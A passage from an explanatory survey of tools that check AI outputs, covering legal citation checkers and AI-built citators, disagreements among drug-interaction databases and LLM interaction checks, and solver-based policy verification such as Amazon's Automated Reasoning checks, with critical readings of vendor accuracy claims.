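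| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 74.8% → 91.0% | 12.0% → 36.7% |

Verma concludes that the prompt makes models more sceptical of everything but no better at telling good citations from bad. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false positive rate tripled, but not those for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions and 23 more in briefs, while its false positive rate rose by less than two points in each.

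GPT-5's recall rose by 14.1 points on passages with a quotation and by 10.5 points on passages without one, so the improvement didn't come only from checking quotations.

Verma suggests splitting the task into two steps, finding the relevant passage in the source and then judging whether it supports the claim. A developer could also require the model to quote the supporting sentence, then use ordinary code to check that the sentence is on the page. This would expose invented quotations like GPT-5's, though the model could still quote a real sentence that supports a different claim.

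Topic matching also causes errors outside the law. Verma cites a 2024 benchmark, CiteME, in which models read an excerpt from a scientific paper and had to identify the work it cited. The models succeeded 4% to 19% of the time, compared with 70% for people. The models' most common mistake was choosing a different paper on a similar topic.

### Tools that combine the checks

Several recent tools look up each citation and then use an LLM to check whether the source supports the statement. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a free, open-source tool built by two master's students. It extracts the case citations from a document, verifies that each case exists and then checks whether the case supports the text.

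The tool runs on Mellea, an IBM framework for controlling what LLMs produce. The developer writes rules for the output as ordinary code, and the framework keeps querying the model until the answer satisfies them. One such rule could require the supporting sentence to appear in the source. However, an answer that satisfies the rules can still be wrong, even after retries.

The students tested Mellea-LRC on 26 public court filings that contained false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. Georgia Tech says Mellea-LRC verifies citations accurately but gives no figures for recall or false positives. The team has published its test data, so others could measure both.

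RealityCheck, a commercial tool, also works in two layers. It first compares the volume number, court and case name with legal databases, and it covers federal statutes as well as cases. AI models then check whether quotations appear in the opinion and whether the opinion supports the claim. Its vendor, BriefCatch (2026), says the tool found every citation error the Fifth Circuit identified in a brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, plus seven the court hadn't mentioned. This test covered one brief, which the company chose. BriefCatch doesn't say whether anyone independently confirmed the seven extra errors, or how many correct citations the tool flagged.

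Filevine ran a larger test of its own checker, LOIS, on 68 federal filings by lawyers in cases where a judge had already identified citation problems. LOIS verified 61.8% of the 2,073 citations and flagged 38.2%. It rated 8.4% as severe, which generally meant that the brief misdescribed a holding or that the citation led to the wrong case or to none.

Filevine (2026) says in its launch announcement that its team "confirmed 174 severe errors". The evaluation supports a weaker claim. It attributes the severe ratings to LOIS, reports no false positive or false negative rate, and states that some flagged items were not confirmed hallucinations. Some flags concerned sources that LOIS couldn't open.

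The evaluation also shows that, with a poorly worded prompt, LOIS may mark a citation "verified" because the case exists, while adding a note that it couldn't confirm the brief's description of the case. Users need to know what the label covers, because anyone who reads only the label would miss that warning.

### Whether a decision is still valid

Even a passage that supports the claim may come from a court decision that is no longer valid. A higher court may have reversed it on appeal, or a court may have overruled it by rejecting its rule in a later case. Courts also weaken decisions by criticising them. More often, they leave the decision standing but distinguish it, which means explaining why it doesn't apply to different facts.

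*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The researchers building this search tool for defence lawyers decided not to search case law directly, partly because the tool might have returned decisions that are no longer good law.

Language models can fall into this trap even when they have the right source. In one example from 2024 that LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* quotes, the research tool Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law. The decision it cited for this was the one that had overruled *Arturo D.*

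Citators are meant to prevent such mistakes. The main ones in the US are Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Westlaw) and BCite (Bloomberg Law). Their editors read new decisions, label how each one treats the earlier decisions it cites, and attach coloured warnings to decisions that later courts have treated negatively.

Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite often disagree. In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one of the three had labelled the later decision's treatment of the earlier one as negative. Ambrogi reports that all three agreed on only 53. Hellyer found that Shepard's had missed or mislabelled 33%, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%. *Is it a "Good" Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) quotes his conclusion that the results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using."

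Hellyer looked only at pairs that at least one citator had flagged, so his figures don't mean that Shepard's is wrong about a third of all decisions. They also leave out any negative treatment that all three services missed, and they are eight years old. LexisNexis published a newer comparison in *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* (2025), but it ran the study itself and sells Shepard's.

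### Building citators with AI

Free databases have lacked a citator because reading every new decision takes a large staff. LLMs could make the work much cheaper. To build a citator for CourtListener, Free Law Project began by testing whether models could recognise when one US Supreme Court decision overrules another. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes a test on about 1,000 citations, 149 of them to overruled decisions. The models received each citation with six sentences on either side.

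Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that found more than 90% of the overrulings and had an F1 score above 80%. Only Mistral Large had a precision above 80%, so at least a fifth of the overrulings that Claude reported were false. Both models are now old, and precision would be lower in ordinary use, where overruled decisions are much rarer.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, asked models which earlier case a Supreme Court decision had overruled. They used 236 pairs of decisions and gave the models the full text of the later one, with a median length of about 17,600 words, instead of a short excerpt. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. In some wrong answers, the models named only one of several overruled cases, and in others they named a case that the court had merely mentioned.

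The researchers then named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, which was always true. GPT-5 got 75% right but answered "no" 55 times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42% right and its other answers were mostly "unknown". For a citator, a wrong "no" is worse than an "unknown" because it leads the lawyer to believe that an overruled case is still good law.

On the open question, GPT-5 did much better with decisions from 1954 onwards (82%) than with those from before 1882 (35%), though the older group had only 17 decisions.

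A citator also has to recognise milder forms of negative treatment. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested this on 239 of Hellyer's pairs, using the paragraphs where the later court discusses the earlier decision. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad labels, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest with a more detailed set, at 67.7%.

These scores are less impressive than they look. One broad label, "limited or distinguished", counted as correct for 156 of the 239 pairs, so a program that always chose it would score 65%. Gemini found only 70% of the decisions that later courts had invalidated, the category that matters most. The scores also can't be compared directly with Hellyer's error rates, because the models received the relevant paragraphs, while a commercial citator has to find them.

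Several companies, including Midpage, Descrybe and Filevine, sell citators that use AI. However, the academic studies tested general-purpose models, and there seems to be no published independent test of these products.

Unlike traditional citators, Filevine's checks a single passage. The user highlights a rule in a decision, and the software looks for later decisions that cite the case or use similar reasoning. An LLM then describes the conflicts and rates how serious they are. This could reveal that a court contradicted an older decision without citing it, which a citator that only follows citations can't detect.

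Filevine says that its citator found all 14 silent conflicts in a test and that KeyCite and Shepard's found none. But the test included only conflicts without citations, which was bound to favour Filevine's method. It doesn't show how the three would compare on ordinary overrulings, or how often Filevine's software reports a conflict that isn't there.

Filevine confirmed to Ambrogi that a lawyer who checks only one holding in a long opinion might not learn that a higher court reversed the decision on another issue. The company suggested that highlighting the whole opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but it hadn't tested that.

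## Comparing medical advice with drug databases

Curated drug databases, like citators, record the judgments of experts who have already read the evidence. CourtListener and PubMed are collections of sources, so someone still has to read a source to learn what it supports. A drug interaction entry lists two drugs, the severity of the interaction, often a rating of the evidence, and advice such as "monitor" or "avoid". A checker can look up the entry without interpreting any source text, but it depends on the experts' decisions about which interactions to include and how severe they are.

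*A practical assessment protocol for clinically relevant P-glycoprotein-mediated drug-drug interactions* describes how Dutch experts produce such entries for interactions involving P-glycoprotein, a protein that transports drugs in the body. They assess the evidence in a standard report, and their recommendations go into Pharmabase, a national drug database that serves about 65% of Dutch community pharmacies and 45% of general practices. When a doctor prescribes two interacting drugs, the software raises an alert and links to background information.

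### From a sentence to a warning

Suppose an AI system drafts this advice for a patient with an irregular heartbeat: "Continue Eliquis 5 mg twice daily and Plavix 75 mg daily, and start amiodarone 200 mg daily." Checking this advice would take five steps.

1. Find the drug names and doses in the text.
2. Map the names to standard codes. Eliquis is a brand of apixaban, and Plavix is a brand of clopidogrel. RxNorm, a vocabulary from the US National Library of Medicine, gives each drug a standard name and links it to the names in commercial interaction software. Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, used RxNorm to merge metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate, two salts of the same drug. They couldn't map names as general as "insulins".
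3. Look up every pair. Each of *n* drugs can pair with *n* − 1 others, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three drugs make three pairs.
4. Compare the advice with the patient's record. For this condition, the US label for apixaban halves the dose if a patient meets two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and a blood test that suggests weak kidneys. The drafted dose is therefore too high for an 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg. Active bleeding would rule out both apixaban and clopidogrel.
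5. Return warnings, graded by severity.

The result of the third step depends on the database. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, compared the entries in three of them, Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. For the pairs in the example, they found:

| Pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
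| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, monitor |
| Apixaban and clopidogrel | Major, monitor | Major, monitor | Major, monitor |
| Amiodarone and apixaban | Major, monitor | Moderate, no action | Moderate, no dose change |

A checker that used Micromedex would advise against combining amiodarone with clopidogrel. One that used Lexicomp and hid minor interactions would show nothing.

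The number of lookups grows quickly with the number of drugs. A patient on eight drugs has 28 pairs to check, and one on 18 drugs, the most on any prescription in this study, has 153.

### How far the databases disagree

Conflicts like the one over amiodarone and clopidogrel are common. Shareef and colleagues ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through all three databases. Every prescription included an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Together the databases flagged 1,143 pairs, but only 107 appeared in all three.

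Kontsioti and colleagues used data from 2018 to 2020 to compare three entire databases: the British National Formulary (BNF), Micromedex and the Thesaurus of the French medicines agency. Only about 6% of the drug pairs appeared in all three. This is partly because the databases cover different drugs, but even among drugs that all three cover, only 16% of the pairs appeared in all of them. Three narrower comparisons also found little overlap: *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (on databases used in Switzerland), *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, and *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* (on patients in Vietnam).

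| Comparison | Databases | Pairs listed | In all of them | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire databases | 3 | 121,351 | 6% | 78% |
| Entire databases, shared drugs only | 3 | 44,719 | 16% | 56% |
| Prescriptions with anticoagulants, UAE | 3 | 1,143 | 9% | 70% |
| Oral anticoagulants, Switzerland | 3 | 2,496 | 13% | 64% |
| Patients with multiple sclerosis | 3 | 1,684 | 19% | 53% |
| Herbal remedies with drugs, Vietnam | 4 | 120 | 2% | 87% |

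The databases agree more on severe interactions. Micromedex lists 28% of the pairs in the BNF, but it gives one of its two highest ratings to 48% of the pairs that the BNF classifies as severe.

Even when databases list the same pair, they often grade it differently. Of the 107 pairs that all three databases listed in the UAE study, Micromedex rated 65 as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. All three agreed on the severity of 39 pairs and on the advice for 35. Some of the disagreement about advice may come from how the researchers grouped it, because they counted "therapy modification" as "avoid or substitute", although in Lexicomp it can also mean a lower dose. For digoxin with amiodarone, Micromedex and Drugs.com recommend a lower dose and Lexicomp recommends modifying the therapy, which may also mean a lower dose.

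Publishers also have different reasons for including an interaction. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may list too many to avoid legal liability for leaving one out. Combining databases doesn't remove the problem. In the UAE data, a checker that warned about every pair in any of the three databases would have flagged 1,143 pairs, nearly twice as many as with Drugs.com alone. If it required all three to agree, it would have flagged 107. Clinicians already override most interaction alerts, so a longer list could make them miss the important ones.

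### ChatGPT-5 in intensive care

If looking up drug pairs depends so much on the database, a developer might ask a language model to judge the interactions instead. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, tested this with the medication lists of 101 adults in intensive care at a hospital in Bursa, Türkiye, who were taking a median of eight drugs. In September 2025 the researchers gave ChatGPT-5 each list and compared its answers with those from UpToDate's interaction checker, which many hospitals use. UpToDate puts interactions into categories B (no action needed), C (monitor), D (consider changing the therapy) and X (avoid the combination). The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to report only D and X interactions.

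The paper reports a sensitivity (recall) of 69.8% and a specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) of 52.4%. Agreement between the two systems was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These figures measure how well ChatGPT-5's severity labels match UpToDate's, not how well it detects interactions. The researchers excluded the 17 patients for whom UpToDate found no D or X interaction, then compared labels for the other 84, counting D as positive and X as negative. Some of the paper's figures also appear to be mixed up. UpToDate put 54 patients in category D, and ChatGPT-5 agreed on 44 of them, so the sensitivity should be 81.5%, but the paper gives that number as the precision. By the same table, the specificity should be 36.7%.

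In fact, ChatGPT-5 raised at least one D or X alert for every one of the 101 patients, including the 17 for whom UpToDate had none. An alert therefore didn't help to distinguish patients who had a serious interaction from those who didn't. The counts for individual alerts are more useful:

| UpToDate's category for the pair | Alerts from ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|
| X (avoid the combination) | 21 |
| D (consider changing the therapy) | 59 |
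| C (monitor) | 262 |
| B (no action needed) | 35 |
| No interaction | 349 |
| Total | 726 |

Only 80 of the 726 alerts, or 11%, concerned pairs that UpToDate puts in category D or X. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 category D interactions. If the two counts cover the same patients, it found 59 of 84 such interactions, a recall of about 70%. The paper doesn't report how many category X interactions the model missed.

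Precision was low partly because serious interactions are rare. The 101 patients had about 3,350 drug pairs in total, estimated from the average length of their medication lists and how much it varied, and UpToDate put roughly 3% of those pairs in D or X. ChatGPT-5 wrongly flagged about a fifth of the rest, producing eight false alerts for every true one.

Ceylan and colleagues suggest that the model warned too often because it had no information about kidney function, liver function or other illnesses. However, UpToDate's checker worked from the same lists, so the missing information can't explain the difference between them. The paper also gives, without explanation, a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which is impossible if 84 of the 101 patients had at least one.

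Other studies cited in the paper show that ChatGPT can flag too many interactions or too few. In 500 standardised oral surgery cases, Tayeb and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 caught 98.0% of the D and X interactions, but with a specificity of 56.7%. Bischof and colleagues, who didn't clearly report which version of ChatGPT they used, found that it identified 80 interactions, while conventional software identified 280.

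### When the database is the answer key

The study treats UpToDate as correct. If ChatGPT-5 finds a real interaction that UpToDate lacks, the study counts it as a false alert, and if both miss an interaction, the study can't detect the omission. Ceylan and colleagues acknowledge this and call UpToDate a comparator rather than a gold standard.

The UAE data show that a database's scores can depend heavily on the standard used. Measured against Micromedex, Lexicomp would have a recall of 57% and a precision of 40%, and Drugs.com would have 37% and 26%. Both are established databases, so these scores reflect disagreement at least as much as error. Some of ChatGPT-5's 349 alerts for drug pairs with no interaction in UpToDate might also match entries in other databases. Experts would have to review a sample of the disagreements to determine which alerts are wrong. Until then, a checker can accurately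 report that advice conflicts with UpToDate, but not that it is wrong.

Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, reduced this problem by also having three pharmacists review every scenario. They wrote 250 scenarios for each of three tasks and took the severity ratings from Lexicomp. The models were small or already old when the paper came out.

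| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma-27B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a proposed severity category is correct | 50% | 61.0% | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Choose which of two drugs interacts with a third | 50% | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |
| Find the interacting pair among four to six drugs | 7–17% | 71.3% | 80.0% | 68.6% |

The models were much better at finding drug interactions than at grading their severity, where MedGemma did no better than a coin toss. Their answers also varied when the same question was repeated. The researchers asked every question nine times, and GPT-4o-mini was right all nine times on only 41.6% of the severity questions. A database lookup returns the same answer every time, at least until the next update.

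When the models had to find the interacting pair in a list, they missed about 20% to 26% of the combinations in category X. They missed, for example, phenytoin with apixaban, which can make the apixaban less effective. But every list contained exactly one interacting pair, and the prompt told the model to find it, so the test couldn't show whether the models would raise false alerts on pairs that don't interact, which was the main problem in the intensive-care study.

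Blotske and colleagues write that conventional software has "100% performance" on this task, but that is true only of interactions already in its database. Still, these results favour using a language model to extract the drug names from free text and a database to supply the interactions.

### Putting the databases inside the system

DrugGPT looks up drug information before it answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it from three models in *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*. The first identifies the knowledge a question requires. The second retrieves it from Drugs.com, PubMed and the UK National Health Service website, using a graph that links diseases, symptoms and drugs. The third writes an answer based on that evidence and shows its sources.

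On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether two drugs interact, DrugGPT scored 97.1%, compared with 68.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 62.8% for GPT-4. Much of this advantage probably comes from DrugGPT's access to the sources, since the other models had to rely on memory. Those models also date from 2023 and 2024.

The answer key has weaknesses too. The interacting pairs came from DDI-Corpus, a research collection that Blotske and colleagues criticise for errors such as listing "warfarin" and "coumadin" as unrelated, although they are the same drug. Zhou and colleagues relied on an interaction checker for the pairs without an interaction, so this half of the test again measured agreement with a database.

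A test on a newer product gives better evidence of what retrieval adds. The researchers asked DrugGPT and GPT-4 which of 200 drugs interact with the 2023 version of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. DrugGPT scored 93.5%, while GPT-4 scored 56.5%, barely better than guessing.

Retrieval helped less when the answer required clinical judgment. DrugGPT had to list suitable drugs based on 500 real conversations between patients and doctors. Only 48.3% of its suggestions matched the doctor's, and it found 35.3% of the drugs the doctor had recommended. Both scores were still more than twice GPT-4's. Some of the mismatches may have been reasonable alternatives.

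DrugGPT's answers still need checking, preferably against a database that it didn't use. Finding an independent one can be hard because databases can draw on each other. According to *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID*, Drugs.com draws on several other databases, including Micromedex.

### Gaps and delays

A checker flags a citation that is missing from its database but not a missing drug interaction, so the user may assume the combination is safe. A good checker would therefore distinguish "no interaction listed" from "drug not in the database".

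Some of the missing drugs are in common use. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* found that Drugs.com lacked 43 psychotropic drugs. Tiapride, an important drug for treating alcohol withdrawal, was missing from the databases the paper examined. Kontsioti and colleagues found no entry in Micromedex for tadalafil with voriconazole, although voriconazole increases the body's exposure to tadalafil.

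Update schedules vary widely. *The Gap in Electronic Drug Information Resources* cites a 2015 review reporting that the online version of Lexicomp's interaction tool was updated daily, the Swiss database Pharmavista monthly, and Micromedex's tool every three months. These schedules may have changed since. *Potential Psychotropic and COVID-19 Drug Interactions* reports that the BNF is updated every six months and *Stockley's Drug Interactions*, a standard reference work, every two years.

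Frequent updates don't guarantee that a particular entry is current. The 2019 edition of the French Thesaurus gave the interaction between the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol its lowest severity rating, while the BNF rated it severe. The French agency raised its rating in 2020. A service can also shut down. The National Library of Medicine ended its free interaction lookup on 2 January 2024, so any checker that relied on it had to find another source.

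Checking drugs in pairs also misses interactions among three or more. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three. *Prevalence of potentially harmful multidrug interactions on medication lists* explains that a third drug can add to the risk from an interacting pair by having the same effect, by slowing the breakdown of the other drugs, or by changing the patient's physiology. In the example above, apixaban and clopidogrel both promote bleeding, and amiodarone can raise the level of apixaban in the blood. The three together may be more dangerous than three separate warnings suggest. Evidence on such groups is scarce. *Opioid Drug-Drug-Drug Interactions and Unintentional Traumatic Injury* found 174 possible three-way interactions with opioids in US insurance data, but these are statistical signals that need further study.

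### Checking a complete answer

Much medical advice is given without a medication list or patient record. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) uses the example of a 23-year-old woman who thinks she might be pregnant and says only that she takes "acne capsules". The capsules are isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, but "acne capsules" is too vague to look up in a drug database. When the researchers asked two models what else they needed to know, GPT-4o asked for details of the medication, but OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, didn't.

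GPT-4o then answered a revised question that named the drug. Both models checked the answer, and so did three pharmacists, who used Google and PubMed. The paper reports that each model agreed with the pharmacists 86% of the time. The check took GPT-4o 42 seconds, the pharmacists 18 minutes on average, and OpenBioLLM 33 minutes on hardware that the researchers hadn't optimised for speed.

The 86% is weak evidence that the models can catch errors. The pharmacists rated 13 of the answer's 16 claims as true and three as mostly true. Each model picked out 13 claims and called them all true. A checker that approved everything would have done equally well. A second test, on 20 separate statements, was more demanding because half of them were false. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 and OpenBioLLM on 19. However, these were short factual claims, such as "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness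 and drowsiness" (false). The researchers queried GPT-4o in September 2024 and OpenBioLLM in January 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Both models missed the most serious problem in the answer. The early advice was for the woman to stop taking isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, but the advice at the end was to stop immediately. The pharmacists said she should stop at once, without waiting for a test. A separate prompt asking for contradictions didn't reveal the conflict. A database entry listing pregnancy as a contraindication wouldn't have revealed it either, because the passages differ only on when she should stop. To catch this error, a checker would need to test each passage against a rule about timing.

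## Turning written rules into logic that a computer can test

A checker can't look up a rule about timing, such as when a patient should stop taking isotretinoin, so someone first has to write the rule as logic. In 1986, Sergot and colleagues did this by hand for the British Nationality Act, using Prolog, a programming language in which a program is largely a list of if-then rules. For example, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent was a citizen or was settled in the country at the time of the birth.

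The program that Sergot's team wrote had to reach its own conclusion about each person. An AI output already contains a conclusion, so a checker only has to test whether the rules support it. LLMs can now also do much of the work of translating rules into logic, which the team did by hand.

### What the solver tests

The checker needs three things in logical form: the rules (R), the facts of the case (F) and the output's conclusion (C). It passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true at once. The solver runs up to three tests:

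1. **Can R and F all hold?** If not, the facts conflict with the rules, or the rules with each other, and the solver stops.
2. **Can R, F and C all hold?** If not, the rules contradict the conclusion.
3. **Can R, F and not-C all hold?** If not, the rules prove the conclusion, because it is true in every situation that the rules and facts allow.

If the answer is yes each time, the rules leave the conclusion open. The first test has to come before the others because contradictory statements stay contradictory whatever is added to them. Without it, the solver could use such statements to both "contradict" and "prove" any conclusion.

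Suppose a company has this leave policy: employees with at least 12 months' service get 25 days a year, employees with less service get 15, and everyone may carry over up to 5 unused days from the previous year. Let *s* be the months of service, *e* the yearly entitlement, *c* the days carried over and *t* the total available. The rules become:

- if *s* ≥ 12, then *e* = 25
- if *s* < 12, then *e* = 15
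- 0 ≤ *c* ≤ 5
- *t* = *e* + *c*

A chatbot then answers questions from an employee with 18 months' service:

| Facts | Chatbot's conclusion | What the solver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 18 | "You have at least 25 days" | A total below 25 would need a negative *c* | Proved |
| *s* = 18 | "You have 32 days" | A total of 32 would need *c* = 7 | Contradicted |
| *s* = 18 | "You have 28 days" | True if *c* = 3, false if *c* = 0 | Open |
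| *s* = 18, *c* = 8 | "You have 33 days" | The facts already break the limit of 5 | Facts and rules conflict |

The open result is useful because the two scenarios reveal what is missing. The chatbot could ask how many days the employee carried over.

The written policy doesn't state the lower limit on *c*, since no human reader would need it. Without that limit, the solver could set *c* to −3 and could no longer prove that the employee has at least 25 days.

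### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold a checker of this kind since August 2025. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for companies that build AI applications. The user guide, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, recommends it for complex rules such as those on mortgage approvals, insurance eligibility and employee benefits. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the system that they built for AWS:

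1. **Extract the rules.** The software splits a policy document into passages, and an LLM turns each passage into variables and rules. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.
2. **Review them.** A fidelity report scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document, and links each rule and variable to the statements behind it. Reviewers who don't read logic can see the rules in structured English, which comes from fixed templates so that an LLM can't add mistakes.
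3. **Test them.** The solver generates scenarios that reveal errors in the rules. Sample questions and answers also test the translation from English.
4. **Translate each answer.** Three LLMs separately turn the question and answer into facts and a conclusion, and a solver compares their translations. By default, all three must agree.
5. **Run the solver** and return the result, with the rules that explain it.

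The four outcomes in the leave example are called Valid, Invalid, Satisfiable (open) and Impossible (facts and rules conflict). Three other results mean that the solver produced no verdict, because the translations disagreed, the LLM couldn't express the text in the policy's variables, or the text or logic was too complex.

An and colleagues use a fictional park to show what a solver can add. The park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. Visitors can also pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says she can't. Without credits she would pay $35.75, but with $15 of credits, bought for $9, she would pay $35.34 in total. Claude Sonnet 3.7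 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer, while the solver found the cheaper combination.

Even so, the system returned Satisfiable for this answer, not Invalid. The rules don't determine whether she buys credits, so the solver treated the purchase as unknown. An ordinary reader would take the question to be whether any way of paying is within her budget, and would call the answer wrong.

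According to the user guide, the system supports only US English, may fail to extract rules from documents with nested conditions or contradictions, and can time out on some calculations, such as those with exponents. It also checks only what the policy's variables can express. The guide's example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might come back as Valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The translation would drop the word "fake", and the solver would then correctly prove that a student with a doctor's note can submit late.

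The checks return findings but don't block anything. The developer's software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. An and colleagues put the average delay at 5 to 15 seconds per answer.

### What "up to 99% accuracy" measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and again in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither announcement defines accuracy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* states that the figure applies to unambiguous translations.

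The claim most likely refers to a measure that An and colleagues call soundness, on which the system scored 99.4%. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in the first version of the same paper, also reported soundness above 99%. The definition is

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers confirmed as Valid ÷ all answers checked)

To measure it, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They removed conditions from some answers, reversed others and combined some that contradict each other. This gave them 377 correct answers and 186 that were wrong, incomplete or without support in the document. They ran each answer three times because LLM translations vary:

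| | Confirmed as Valid | Not confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

The system wrongly confirmed 10 of 1,689 answers, which gives the 99.4%, but it failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85%. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was only about 42%. A customer who takes the advertisement literally would expect the system to recognise 99 out of 100 correct answers, but it recognised only 15 out of 100 in this test.

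A checker can score high on soundness by confirming very little, and one that never confirmed anything would score 100%. LINC, a research system in the same comparison, reached 99.9% by confirming only 76 answers, one of them wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report recall, the share of correct answers confirmed (14.9%).

Of the 179 answers that Amazon's system confirmed, 5.6% were wrong. The error rate would be lower for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, because a third of the answers in the test were wrong. The errors in the test were mechanical changes, which An and colleagues say may not resemble the mistakes LLMs make in practice.

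They defend the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm in a regulated industry than an unnecessary referral to staff. That may be true, but if 85% of correct answers need a referral or a rewrite, the checker saves staff little work. Recall is low partly because all three translations must agree. With a single translation, the system confirmed 28% of the correct answers, but it also confirmed 27 bad answers instead of 10.

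Better rules help too. The main test used rules straight from the LLM, with no human review. In a small case study on Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the extracted rules:

| | Correct answers confirmed | Wrong answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Before human review | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 |
| After human review | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 |

Only about a third of these test items were new to the people who revised the rules, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions. More than half of the correct answers still went unconfirmed.

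An LLM can also use the solver's findings to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the system rated Valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. Most of the gain came from open answers, which often lack only a condition. In the leave example, "You have 28 days" could become "You have 28 days if you carried over 3". The system graded the revised answers itself, so the increase doesn't prove that they were all correct. In a separate breakdown, no answer rated Impossible became Valid within five rounds, because rewording an answer can't fix contradictory rules.

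### Where the two translations go wrong

A solver's proof applies only to the formulas it receives. Suppose the software had mistranslated "at least 12 months" as "more than 12 months", writing *s* > 12 in the first rule and *s* ≤ 12 in the second. The formulas would then give an employee with exactly 12 months' service 15 days a year, and the solver would mark the correct answer of 25 as wrong. An LLM can also mistranslate the answer. If it turned "I've worked here for a year and a half" into *s* = 1.5 instead of *s* = 18, the solver would apply the rule for new employees and prove the wrong answer of 15 days.

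AWS's troubleshooting guide describes a similar ambiguity, in which one translation turns "5%" into 5 and another turns it into 0.05. AWS tells developers to specify the format in the variable's description. Comparing three translations catches such mistakes only when the models disagree, so if all three write *s* = 1.5, the system assigns full confidence to the wrong number.

According to *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking the reasoning of AI models, a faithful translation of rules into code must include every rule and match each one on every input. The framework has an LLM write a formal specification of the policy first, then the code and a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof doesn't cover the step from the English policy to the specification, where a misreading is most likely.

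Several projects check this step by translating the logic back into English and comparing the result with the original rule. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that such a check found 26 of 31 errors in rules about who may access which data. In the five it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but otherwise stayed close to the original wording. A missing condition is serious in a compliance rule because it can turn a limited permission into a general one.

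*VeriTrans* (Liu and Srivastva, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It kept only translations that still resembled the original when translated back. About 68% of the test items passed this filter, and about 94% of those led to the right answer. The whole test set also scored about 94%, so the filter discarded about a third of the translations without noticeably improving accuracy.

### FOL-Proof: checking a translation against grammar

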